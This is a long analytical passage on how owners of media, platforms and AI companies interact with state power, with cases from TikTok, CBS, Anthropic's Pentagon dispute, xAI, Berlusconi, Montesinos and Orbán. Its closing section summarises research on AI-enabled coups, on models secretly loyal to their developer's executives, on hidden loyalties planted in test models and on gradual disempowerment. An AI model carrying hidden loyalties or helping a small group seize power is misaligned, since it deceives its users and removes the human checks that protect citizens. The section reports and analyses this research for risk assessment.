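The new company retrains TikTok's recommendation algorithm on American users' data. Oracle stores the algorithm in its cloud and checks that the company follows the security terms. Oracle is part-owner, paid supplier and inspector of the same business, which gives it a financial reason to overlook problems. But Oracle has only one of seven board seats, so it cannot control the feed by itself.

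Days after the sale, users complained that posts critical of the government were getting no views. TikTok blamed a power failure at a data centre, which could have caused the problem. Complaints alone cannot establish political interference, so researchers would need to compare the feed before and after the sale, using test accounts like those in the audits of X.

### What regulators asked of CBS and what its owners chose

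In October 2024 Trump sued CBS over its editing of an interview with Kamala Harris. CBS's owner, Paramount, was then controlled by Shari Redstone and was trying to merge with David Ellison's company Skydance in an $8 billion deal. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had to approve the transfer of CBS's station licences. Paramount settled with Trump for $16 million in July 2025, and the FCC approved the deal about three weeks later. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the lawsuit had played no part in the review.

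| Change | Date | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| $16 million settlement with Trump | July 2025 | Paramount under Redstone, while the FCC review was pending |
| Cancellation of Stephen Colbert's *Late Show* announced | July 2025 | Management under Redstone, citing losses |
| Ombudsman for complaints of bias, no diversity programmes | July 2025 | Skydance, in written promises to the FCC |
| Bari Weiss, founder of The Free Press, becomes editor-in-chief of CBS News | October 2025 | The Ellisons' Paramount |
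| *60 Minutes* report on a prison in El Salvador postponed | December 2025 | Weiss |
| Colbert's interview with James Talarico kept off television | February 2026 | The show, after CBS lawyers warned about FCC rules on equal time |

Only the promises to the FCC are clear evidence of state influence over the newsroom. Anna Gomez, the commissioner who voted against the deal, objected that they gave the government a say in editorial decisions. The settlement is more ambiguous evidence. It cost 0.2 per cent of the value of the deal, so paying made sense even if Redstone saw only a small risk that the lawsuit would delay approval.

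Owners normally have the right to choose an editor, and no public evidence shows that the government asked for Weiss. She said the prison report needed more work, including an interview with an official. Its reporter, Sharyn Alfonsi, replied that lawyers had cleared it and that requiring an interview would let officials stop any report by refusing to comment. CBS broadcast it four weeks later. In December 2025, Trump complained that the new owners of *60 Minutes* were no better than the old ones, which is hard to reconcile with government control of the newsroom.

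The Ellison family soon needed the government's approval again. In February 2026 Paramount agreed to buy Warner Bros. Discovery, the owner of CNN, for about $110 billion, a deal subject to antitrust review. The Wall Street Journal had reported in December 2025 that David Ellison assured officials he would make sweeping changes at CNN. Because an owner who keeps buying companies repeatedly needs approval, officials may be able to influence coverage without ever mentioning a particular broadcast.

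### Anthropic's two restrictions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. The terms barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked to use Claude for "all lawful uses". According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and believed AI allowed surveillance that existing law had not anticipated.

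On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it. Together, the threats implied that the company was both dangerous and indispensable. Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with it.

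Hegseth's ban threatened Anthropic's corporate sales and its access to processors, as well as its government revenue. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted the company with concerns, and it feared losing billions of dollars in 2026. Because SpaceX is a military contractor, the ban would have prevented it from leasing Anthropic the processors near Memphis, but a court had suspended the ban by the time the companies agreed on the lease in May.

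The government had a serious argument that voters can remove a president who misuses weapons but not a software company's chief executive. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump, argued in court that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Musk's refusal to activate Starlink near Crimea shows that a supplier's own judgement can affect a military operation.

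Anthropic did not engage in hold-up, though. It repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth said he had many suppliers to choose from. Its restrictions were purely contractual, since the company could neither see how the military used Claude nor block a forbidden use. The Pentagon could have ended the dispute by buying from someone else. The designation and the ban on contractors went further, and they also showed other suppliers what might happen if they refused.

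### Opposite rulings under two laws

Hegseth relied on two statutes. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product. Anthropic had to challenge them separately because Congress assigned cases under the 2018 law to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

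In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued. On 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. The Pentagon had accepted the same restrictions for two years, and had given Anthropic a high-level security clearance, before designating it a risk. The memo justifying the designation was written after Trump and Hegseth announced the measures, and it cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Two days later the memo's author e-mailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to a deal. Lin accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, but ruled that it could not punish Anthropic for its views.

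The D.C. Circuit was less sympathetic to Anthropic. In April it refused to suspend the other designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military technology in wartime, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its speech.

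Lin's order contains evidence against that explanation. The government had told her it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude's behaviour regardless of what the contract allowed. If that risk was real, accepting the term would not have removed it.

### Why training a model counted as a security risk

The D.C. Circuit's majority gave "manipulate" and "deny" their ordinary dictionary meanings. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), it took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to allow something. Neither definition requires a bad motive. CCIA, a technology trade association, supported Anthropic in the case.

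Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch", and Lin had found that the company could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. But the Pentagon will want newer versions, which Anthropic will also train, and training affects what a model refuses to do. The majority wrote that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On this reasoning, Anthropic's control over future versions was enough to create a risk, even if it never changed the installed one.

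The majority was right that developers have this influence. xAI has repeatedly changed Grok's political answers, and tests before installation may not reveal every refusal. But its argument applies to every AI developer, and the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Such a broad definition lets the defence secretary choose which developer to exclude.

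Judge Karen Henderson warned in her dissent that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk designation. She read the law as aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a contractor openly enforcing its terms. The Pentagon has not publicly designated SpaceX. Unlike Anthropic, SpaceX can restrict a service while soldiers are using it, regardless of who ordered the Starshield limits.

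Both rulings remained in force in November, so the Pentagon and its contractors had to keep Claude out of the department's systems, while the government-wide ban and the ban on all business between Anthropic and contractors stayed blocked. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the panel's ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

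Congress could also narrow the law. By July a defence bill contained language against designating American companies because they declined contract terms, according to *dispatch from anthropic v department of war summary judgment* (2026).

### The pollution suit against xAI

In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, and other groups sued xAI over dozens of gas turbines that power a data centre in Southaven, Mississippi. They say xAI needed a permit under the Clean Air Act and that the turbines endanger people living nearby. On 15 June, three days after SpaceX's shares began trading, the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and to dismiss the lawsuit. It argued that the data centre was "critical to the economy" and the military (Daly and Condon, 2026, *In boost to Musk, Justice Department seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit*). It also said permits were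 Mississippi's responsibility and that the state had decided xAI did not need one.

On 23 October the department filed a claim against the NAACP. It cited the military's use of Grok and asked the court to declare that the suit could not continue over the government's objection, as Bot Mutiny's *U.S. Moves to Block NAACP Suit Over xAI Grok Turbines* (2026) reports. The Clean Air Act lets private citizens sue polluters and lets the government intervene. The department argues that the right to intervene includes a right to have the suit dismissed, and that the Constitution gives the executive authority over enforcing federal law.

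Such control has some precedent in the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue fraudsters on the government's behalf but expressly allows the government to dismiss their cases. The Clean Air Act has no such provision. Congress let citizens sue partly because officials sometimes fail to enforce the law, and a government veto would make those suits useless against any polluter the president wanted to protect.

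Musk's donations to Trump and the Republicans do not prove a bargain, because the administration promotes AI data centres and has weakened environmental rules for other businesses too. If the department stayed out of similar suits against data centres whose owners had given Trump nothing, that would be stronger evidence of one.

### Threats and favours

In Khomyanin and Prüfer's model, an owner has power over the state when officials tolerate harm because they fear losing a service. In Anthropic's case, the state instead threatened the owner with the loss of customers. The TikTok sale may have been an exchange of favours, in which both sides gain and someone else loses. The president gained approved owners, and Oracle gained a stake and a secure customer, but there is no public evidence that the president asked for political help in return.

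Courts deal better with threats than with favours, because a threatened company has a reason to sue. Anthropic's suit forced the government to hand over its memo and e-mails. When a favour satisfies both the owner and the president, only outsiders will object, and they may have no right to sue. The residents near xAI's turbines have that right under the Clean Air Act, which is why the department's claim to a veto matters beyond this data centre.

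Combined ownership can protect an owner from the state if the state needs what he supplies. In June 2025, Trump and Musk quarreled over the tax bill, and Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire Dragon, the spacecraft that carries American astronauts to the space station, but withdrew the threat within hours. Trump did not carry out his threat either. Anthropic had no comparable protection because it had one main product and competitors ready to replace it.

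The state can put more pressure on owners whose businesses need licences, merger approvals or government contracts that could go to a competitor. Suppose a family has $200 billion, including $10 billion in a news company. If angering the president would reduce the value of its other businesses by 1 per cent, it would lose $1.9 billion. The family would lose less by softening the news coverage, even if that reduced the news company's value by 15 per cent, or $1.5 billion. A publisher who owned only the news company would not have this reason to give in.

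Even an owner who is hard to coerce may therefore have a vulnerable newsroom or platform, because he can use his bargaining power to protect his most valuable businesses and offer favourable coverage as a minor concession. A company with few other holdings can resist, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic also had customers outside government, a reputation for caution to protect and a judge willing to act within weeks. Researchers could separate the effect of ownership from these advantages by comparing news outlets whose parent companies are awaiting a government decision with similar outlets whose parents are not, and checking whether their coverage of the government changes after the decision.

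## Controlled media in Italy, Peru and Hungary

Governments and media owners were trading favours long before Musk bought Twitter. In Italy a television owner became prime minister. In Peru an intelligence chief bribed television owners to keep a president in power, and in Hungary businessmen close to the governing party bought up much of the press. The leaders in all three countries eventually lost power, so their cases show both how far controlling the media helped them and how it failed them.

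### Berlusconi's route from television to office

From 1976 Italian law let private television stations broadcast only locally. Silvio Berlusconi got round this by having formally independent local stations show the same programmes at the same time, and he launched Canale 5 this way in 1980. The Constitutional Court declared such arrangements illegal in 1981, but he kept expanding and had bought two rivals, Italia 1 and Rete 4, by 1984. In October that year, judges in three cities ordered his transmitters confiscated. Prime minister Bettino Craxi, Berlusconi's political sponsor, lifted the restrictions by emergency decree (Durante, Pinotti and Tesei, 2018, *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*), and parliament later made the decree law. By the end of 1990 the three channels, which became Mediaset, reached 98 per cent of Italians.

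Corruption scandals in 1992 and 1993 destroyed the parties that had protected Mediaset. The left wanted to reform the media industry and looked likely to win the next election, so Berlusconi founded his own party, Forza Italia, in December 1993 and won in March 1994. His first government fell within a year, but he governed again from 2001 to 2006 and from 2008 to November 2011.

No Italian law required Silvio Berlusconi to give up his companies. As prime minister he also had influence over the public broadcaster, RAI. Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) count ten years between 1994 and 2011 in which he controlled six of the seven national channels. When he was in opposition, he still owned three of them, and executives he had appointed remained at the others.

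### Slanted news and light entertainment

News on RAI moved to the right while Berlusconi was in power from 2001 to 2006. In *Partisan Control, Media Bias, and Viewer Responses*, Durante and Knight (2012) used surveys from before and after the change of government to study how viewers reacted. Some left-leaning viewers switched from RAI's main channel to another public channel that was closer to the left. This offset a significant part of the change in content, but not all. Viewers could respond this way because they knew roughly where each channel stood and still had a left-leaning one to turn to. People whose feed on X has moved to the right will find the shift harder to notice, because nobody else sees the same feed.

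Mediaset began to influence voters before it had any news programmes. In the mid-1980s it devoted about 63 per cent of its airtime to light entertainment and 27 per cent to films, and it introduced newscasts only in 1991. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei investigated whether people who received these channels early went on to vote differently. Mediaset reached large, prosperous towns first, so a simple comparison of towns would have been misleading. They instead calculated how strong the signal from the 1,710 transmitters of 1985 would have been without mountains in the way, and compared nearby towns that differed mainly in how much of the signal the terrain blocked. These differences were unrelated to how the towns had voted from 1976 to 1992.

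Forza Italia's share of the vote in 1994 was 0.85 percentage points higher for each standard deviation of additional signal strength. The effect stayed between 0.7 and 1.0 points in the next four elections, up to 2008, although nearly every town had the channels by 1990 and early reception meant only about three more years of exposure. Durante and colleagues estimate that without entertainment television in the 1980s, Forza Italia would have received about 1.5 points less in 1994 and Berlusconi's coalition would have won 18 fewer seats. This assumes that every year of exposure had the same effect and that the main rival coalition would have gained whatever Forza Italia lost.

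The effect came from the people who watched the most television. In survey data, early exposure to Mediaset raised support for Forza Italia by 7.8 points among people who were under 10 in 1985 and by 9.8 points among those who were 55 or older, but had no significant effect on the ages in between. People who had watched early as children did worse on reading and arithmetic tests as adults and were less interested in politics, and Forza Italia was especially popular with such voters. The older viewers had become attached to Mediaset and kept watching when it added news that favoured Berlusconi. The average effect in the survey is almost 3 points, more than three times the estimate from actual votes, so the survey is better evidence of which viewers changed than of the size of the change.

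By 2013 the towns with early reception no longer gave Forza Italia extra votes, but they gave extra votes to the Five Star Movement, a new populist party that Berlusconi did not control. Entertainment television seems to have made people more receptive to populists in general, so an owner can influence an electorate for decades without being able to choose who benefits. The effect outlasted the difference in exposure that caused it, just as the influence of X's algorithm persisted through the accounts people had come to follow.

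### Advertisers who wanted favours

Companies could also legally enrich Berlusconi while he was prime minister by buying advertising on Mediaset. In *Market-Based Lobbying*, DellaVigna, Durante and colleagues (2016) compared television advertising from 1993 to 2009 when he was in and out of office. They expected the biggest changes in heavily regulated industries, which had the most to gain from a friendly government, and asked Italian economists to rate how regulated each industry was.

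In their model, an advertisement on Mediaset is worth *b* more to a regulated company when Berlusconi governs. If such companies make up a share *r* of advertisers and airtime is fixed, the price rises by roughly *b* × *r*. If *b* is €1,000 and *r* is 0.4, the price rises by about €400, so a regulated company still gains €600 per advertisement and buys more of them. An unregulated company pays the additional €400 for no added benefit, so it moves some of its advertising to RAI.

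When Berlusconi was in power, Mediaset's advertising prices rose relative to RAI's while its share of the audience stayed fairly constant, and regulated industries shifted their advertising towards Mediaset more than unregulated ones did. DellaVigna and colleagues estimate that these changes added more than €1 billion to Mediaset's profits over nine years of Berlusconi governments, and that the regulated companies expected about €2 billion in benefits. They did not trace any favours. They also could not rule out that companies advertised because they feared punishment, which would make the payments closer to extortion than to lobbying.

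Even with these advantages, Berlusconi's coalition narrowly lost the elections of 1996 and 2006. In 2011 he resigned amid a debt crisis and scandals, and an unelected government of experts replaced his. In 2013 Italy's highest criminal court upheld his conviction for tax fraud in Mediaset's purchases of film rights, and the Senate expelled him. Italy's elections and courts were under strain, but they still constrained him. But he kept Mediaset through every defeat, which helped him return to office twice.

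### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran Peru's intelligence service under president Alberto Fujimori (1990–2000), controlled television channels he didn't own. He bribed judges, legislators and media owners to keep Fujimori in office. He demanded receipts and filmed the meetings, partly so he could expose anyone who betrayed him. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses these records to list what he paid to undermine democratic checks in the regime's last three years.

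| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated monthly total |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | About $250,000 |
| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 for a majority in Congress |
| Owners of the three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

The figures for judges are the least certain, because many records are missing. McMillan and Zoido conclude that television was the strongest check, since Montesinos was willing to pay so much more to disable it. Millions of citizens could learn from television what the government was doing and act against it, even if judges and legislators did not.

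The size of a bribe also depends on what the seller can demand. Judges usually received bribes of two or three times their official salary, a sum that would hardly have interested a wealthy channel owner. Montesinos needed only a majority in Congress, so if one legislator asked for too much, he could approach another. But he needed every channel with a large audience, because a single one could broadcast what the others suppressed, so each owner could hold out for a high price. The prices are good evidence that Montesinos feared television, but they don't prove that television was ten times as important as Congress.

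Bribing judges, which cost Montesinos less than bribing television channels, also helped him control television. In 1997 Channel 2 reported on torture within the intelligence service and on Montesinos's unexplained income. The government stripped the channel's majority owner, Baruch Ivcher, of his Peruvian citizenship, and minority shareholders took over. At least two judges who handled Ivcher's case received payments of $3,000 to $5,000 from Montesinos. An independent court might have prevented him from gaining control of the channel. The new owners then signed a contract for $500,000 a month that let Montesinos review each day's news before broadcast and barred any mention of election candidates without his written approval.

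Montesinos also rewarded media companies with public money and favours. The state became Peru's largest advertiser, increasing its spending by 52 per cent between 1997 and 1999. Media companies could settle unpaid taxes by carrying government advertisements. Channel 13 dismissed a popular commentator in return for business help and favours from judges.

### How one video helped to end the regime

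Montesinos left some outlets alone because he thought they were too small to matter. The newspaper *El Comercio* printed about 80,000 copies a day, while Channel 4 reached some two million people. *El Comercio* might have refused a bribe anyway, since it was financially sound and one family had controlled it since 1898. It also owned Channel N, a cable news channel with only tens of thousands of subscribers.

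In September 2000 Channel N broadcast one of Montesinos's own recordings, showing him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. More videos followed on television. Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax, and the authorities later arrested Montesinos in Venezuela.

Fujimori's government was already vulnerable when the video aired. He had persuaded Congress to override the constitution's term limit, then won a third term that May in an election that many people considered rigged. The recording proved what many already suspected. The evidence was so strong that Channel N's small audience mattered little, but the channel needed an owner willing to broadcast it. Montesinos had spent more than $3 million a month on television, but he lost control when the video aired on Channel N, the one private channel he had not bothered to buy.

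### Hungary's press before 2026

Viktor Orbán's Fidesz party combined control of public media with its allies' ownership of private media. After it returned to power in 2010, businessmen close to the party bought newspapers, websites and the national channel TV2. In October 2016 the Austrian owner of *Népszabadság*, the largest left-leaning daily, shut it down. Within weeks he sold its publisher to a company linked to Lőrinc Mészáros, a childhood friend of Orbán's who had grown rich on public contracts. Owners who resisted a takeover came under economic pressure. According to the trade news site CEETV, the broadcaster RTL faced a punitive advertising tax in 2014, which many saw as a response to its independent news.

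In 2018, owners friendly to Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary gave hundreds of outlets to the Central European Press and Media Foundation (KESMA). The government declared the merger of strategic national importance, which exempted it from ordinary competition rules. Pooling the outlets made it harder for a single owner to change sides, as Lajos Simicska, once Orbán's most important media ally, had done in 2015.

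The Hungarian government placed much of its advertising with friendly outlets, so taxpayers helped to finance them. Because the owners knew where their income came from, the government did not need to censor every article. In Italy, companies paid the prime minister's channels in the hope of favours, whereas in Hungary the state paid private owners for support. This made KESMA's outlets useful to Fidesz but dependent on the party staying in office.

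RTL, the news site 444.hu and the political YouTube channel Partizán stayed independent. Péter Magyar, a former Fidesz insider, launched his political career on Partizán, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Hungary Got a Fresh Start. Will Its Media?* Orbán's allies owned newspapers, radio stations and television channels, but not YouTube or Facebook. If an ally had also owned the main video platform, Magyar would have found it much harder to reach voters.

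### The April 2026 election and its aftermath

On 12 April 2026 Magyar's party, Tisza, won two-thirds of the seats in parliament on the highest turnout since the fall of communism (Central European Times, 2026). Voters were tired of corruption allegations and a stagnant economy, The Star reports in *Orban's media empire crumbles after Hungary election defeat* (2026). Captured media could change what Hungarians heard about prices or hospitals, but they also had their own experience of both.

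Magyar had called the state media a "factory of lies", and the day after the election he announced that he would suspend their operations. Journalists at the state news agency MTI started demanding editorial independence right after the election, according to Јаковљевић's *Мађарску чека највећа медијска реформа у савременој историји* (2026). Pester Lloyd's *Echte öffentliche Medien statt Parteipropaganda* (2026) describes the government's bill, which abolished MTVA, the organisation that ran public broadcasting, and promised MTI independence. Parliament passed it on 23 June.

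The reform is unfinished and carries risks. By November the government had created new companies for MTI and the broadcaster and was planning up to 160 job cuts. Pester Lloyd's *Ungarns Staatsmedien* (2026) concludes that the law guarantees independence while centralising control, and that the public media are not yet independent in practice. In July the Committee to Protect Journalists called the first steps promising but wanted lasting safeguards against political interference (*CPJ's Hungary’s initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed*, 2026). A governing party with two-thirds of the seats in parliament could capture the public media again, especially if its supporters expect journalists to back it.

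The Hungarian government has already taken over the assets of several dozen foundations that managed public property such as universities. This was one of 27 conditions for €16 billion in EU money, and PCh24.pl's *Węgry* (2026) predicts lawsuits. KESMA is also a foundation, but seizing its newspapers would be harder to justify because private owners donated them. It would be safer to end biased state advertising, apply competition law to KESMA and let its outlets survive if they can find readers and commercial advertisers.

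### What Hungary says about breakdown

Hungary's public media and media regulator had largely stopped checking the government. By a strict definition they had not broken down, because an ordinary election in April 2026 made it possible to restore them. Nobody could be sure of that outcome beforehand. Orbán had governed for sixteen years, and the European Centre for Press and Media Freedom (2026) and its partners described Hungary as the EU's worst country for media freedom.

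The size of Tisza's victory also mattered, because changing the constitution or the many laws that Fidesz had protected takes a two-thirds majority in the 199-seat parliament. If Tisza had won only 120 seats, it could have governed but could not have repealed those laws, and officials appointed by Fidesz could have kept their posts for years. The election could then have removed the government without repairing the checks it had weakened. Fidesz had redesigned the electoral system to reward the largest party, which helped Tisza pass the two-thirds mark.

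Three cases can't show how often captured media recover, particularly since all three leaders lost power. In Turkey, where business groups friendly to the government also own much of the press, the president is still in power.

| | Italy | Peru | Hungary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who captured whom | A media owner won office and gained influence over public television | An intelligence chief bribed private owners | A governing party's allies bought outlets |
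| Main source of control | Ownership and appointments | Cash, favours and blackmail | State advertising and friendly owners |
| Rivals that survived | A left-leaning public channel, newspapers | Channel N, two newspapers, a magazine | RTL, news websites, YouTube channels |
| How it ended | Election defeats, then a debt crisis | Leaked videos after a disputed election | A landslide election defeat |
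| What outlasted it | Berlusconi's ownership of Mediaset | Criminal cases against some 1,600 people | KESMA and an unfinished reform |

### From television channels to feeds and satellites

The contrast between Mediaset and KESMA suggests that an owner with his own income can survive a political defeat much better than one who depends on government money. Musk is closer to Berlusconi in this respect because most of SpaceX's revenue comes from outside the federal government, so he will still control X and Grok whichever party governs.

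The Italian advertising study is also relevant to Elon Musk's businesses. Companies that want to benefit from his political influence can advertise on X, rent his data centres or buy his satellite service, and none of these payments counts as a political donation. Researchers could repeat the study by checking whether heavily regulated companies increased their spending on X more than less regulated ones did while Musk was in government. They would have to account for his personal influence on advertisers, who may have feared his lawsuits as well as his allies in government.

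Other lessons depend on television channels being scarce. Between 2008 and 2012, Italian regions switched to digital television on different dates, which multiplied the number of free channels. Barone and colleagues found that the switch reduced the vote for Berlusconi's coalition by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points in the region they studied. His control of television had been valuable partly because viewers had few other channels to watch. Montesinos could likewise control what most of Peru's television audience saw by bribing a handful of owners, but he couldn't have bribed every podcaster and anonymous account online.

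Social networks let many more people speak publicly, but a few companies still decide which of them most people see. A platform owner can rank thousands of speakers' posts lower instead of bribing them. In Peru, Montesinos met channel owners every day to plan the evening news, and he left contracts and receipts behind. Changing a ranking algorithm takes fewer accomplices. It is also harder to detect, because each user of a feed or chatbot sees something different, whereas everyone in Peru saw the same evening news.

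AI could also weaken the kind of evidence that brought down Fujimori. In 2000 few people could have faked a convincing video of Montesinos counting out money, but today a government could dismiss such a recording as AI-generated. A journalist would need bank records, witnesses or the original file to support it. Users of X ask Grok whether posts are genuine, so the owner of X and Grok could influence how many people see a leaked video and whether they believe it.

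Satellites, like broadcasting, need scarce radio frequencies, which gives governments some leverage through licences. Otherwise, the television cases are a poor guide to satellites. Italians who disliked the news on one channel could change to another within seconds, and even Peruvians with no honest channel could buy *El Comercio*, but an army that loses its satellite link may have no substitute for years.

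## AI that replaces the people an owner would need

Vladimiro Montesinos needed judges, legislators and television owners to keep Alberto Fujimori in power, and a recording of one bribe helped bring both men down. People who want to escape democratic checks have always needed others to carry out their plans, and soldiers, officials and engineers can refuse an order or report it. If AI systems did these people's work, a president or a company owner could act with far fewer accomplices.

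Suppose a plot fails if any participant exposes it, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, independently of the others. With 1,000 participants, the chance that everyone keeps quiet is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. With ten participants, it is about 90 per cent.

Copies of one AI model share the same training, so they act more alike than human staff do, even though people influence one another's decisions. If one copy obeys an unlawful order, thousands of others probably will too, but if the model reliably refuses such orders, every copy will refuse. AI could therefore be a weaker or a stronger check on an owner than human staff, depending on who trains it and how.

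### A sudden seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the best-known version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry that leaders of AI companies, heads of state or military officials could use AI to seize power, even if the AI does exactly what its owner wants. Davidson also discusses this concern in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

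One danger is AI openly loyal to a single person. Soldiers and civil servants usually owe loyalty to the law or a constitution. A head of government who replaced them with AI could make it obey him personally, and there would then be no officer to refuse an order to arrest his opponents.

A model could also be secretly loyal to the chief executive of the company that trained it while seeming to serve its users. Developers use AI to help build later models, so the loyalty could pass to its successors. A government might unknowingly buy such a model for its offices and weapons. *AI Integrity* (2026) warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation when AI suddenly becomes much more capable, and that organisations already blur the line between editorial standards and enforced loyalty. xAI's changes to Grok's political answers are hard to classify as one or the other, though they gave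 Musk no command over officials or soldiers.

Exclusive access to the most capable AI would be dangerous even if the AI had no hidden loyalties. If only a handful of people could use it for planning, hacking or designing weapons, they would have the equivalent of a huge expert staff that would never leak to the press.

### States that no longer need their citizens

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a slower process that nobody has to plan. They argue that states serve their citizens partly because citizens vote, but perhaps more because states need them as taxpayers, workers and soldiers. Governments funded by oil depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep elites and the army loyal. Other governments could be in the same position if AI produced most of their countries' income.

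A state that gets 80 per cent of its revenue from workers loses 20 per cent of its income if a quarter of them refuse to pay. If AI companies later supply 80 per cent of the revenue and workers only 20, the same revolt would cost the state 5 per cent. The government would then depend more on the companies' owners than on its citizens, and it would have much more to fear from a few AI companies leaving, which is the threat that Lindblom and Hirschman described.

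Each step towards this could look sensible, because AI might make public services cheaper and faster, and a state that refused to use it could fall behind its rivals. Some remedies could make the problem worse. If the government supported people who had lost their wages to AI, they would depend on a state that no longer needed them. Owners might not keep their power, though. Kulveit and colleagues cite the argument that England's landed aristocracy lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution despite its strong starting position.

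### Where the threshold would lie

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that the critical point comes when AI can replace everyone whose cooperation a small group still needs. Courts and elections might work normally until then and break down soon afterwards, so signs of strain would give little warning.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may live well and still vote but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to secure food or basic freedom. They describe no single moment when people lose power, and they leave the location of any tipping point between the two as a question for research.

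*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats disempowerment as permanent when people have no realistic way to regain control. Delegating decisions to AI does not meet that criterion while people can still overrule it, replace it or change the institutions that use it. This criterion is close to the definition of breakdown for a single democratic check.

The two accounts can also be combined. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) classes concentration of power as a risk that accumulates, but years of accumulation could also make a coup easier, because every office that replaces its staff with AI for ordinary reasons leaves fewer people who could refuse to cooperate.

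In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that accounts of gradual decline include only feedback that makes matters worse. People also organise, protest and change their minds, so a decline may stop or reverse, as in Hungary's 2026 election. Kulveit and colleagues argued in 2025 that resistance would be hard because companies can use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion. Jedlička's objection is strongest now, while employers and governments still need human workers. A strike would achieve much less if AI could do the strikers' jobs.

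### What a platform, data and satellites would add

AI alone would not give an owner an audience or a communications network, but a platform and satellites could. He could use the platform to slow news of a coup and make it harder for opponents to organise. The experiments on X's feed found only modest changes in opinion, so the platform probably couldn't make people welcome a coup, but confusing them might be enough in the first hours. Linked personal records could help him identify likely opponents. Satellites could keep his supporters connected, and the restrictions on Ukraine's drones show that losing such a link can hamper an army.

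The owner may gain the larger advantage earlier, because a government that depends on the owner's satellites has a reason to overlook warning signs, as in Khomyanin and Prüfer's model. It may delay until intervention is much harder.

However, owning several of these layers also makes the owner dependent on many people whom AI cannot yet replace, because rockets and data centres need technicians, electricity and licences. Courts can also put pressure on the owner through bank accounts and paying customers, as Brazil's Supreme Court did when it froze Starlink's accounts.

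### How much of this holds in 2026

| What would have to be true | Evidence in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI can replace the people a plotter needs | Strong for programming, partial for research. The main measurements do not cover soldiers or police |
| One group has much better AI than everyone else | Weak, because several companies compete closely |
| The AI serves that group without anyone stopping it | Researchers have planted hidden loyalties in test models, but no case in a widely used model is publicly known |
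| Control of AI becomes control of a state | No known case |
| Nobody can reverse the result | No known case |

The best evidence on the first step comes from AI developers. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI writes more than 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic adds to its software. In August 2026, AI led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. AI "leads" work when it completes most of a task from a broad request while people supervise and approve the result. None of the work that Anthropic measured was fully autonomous, and people still made the major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues report that leading companies expect AI to develop its own successors without human involvement by 2027 or 2028. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*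 says that this is not inevitable but warns that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

METR, an independent evaluator, spent 11 weeks examining how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the speed estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

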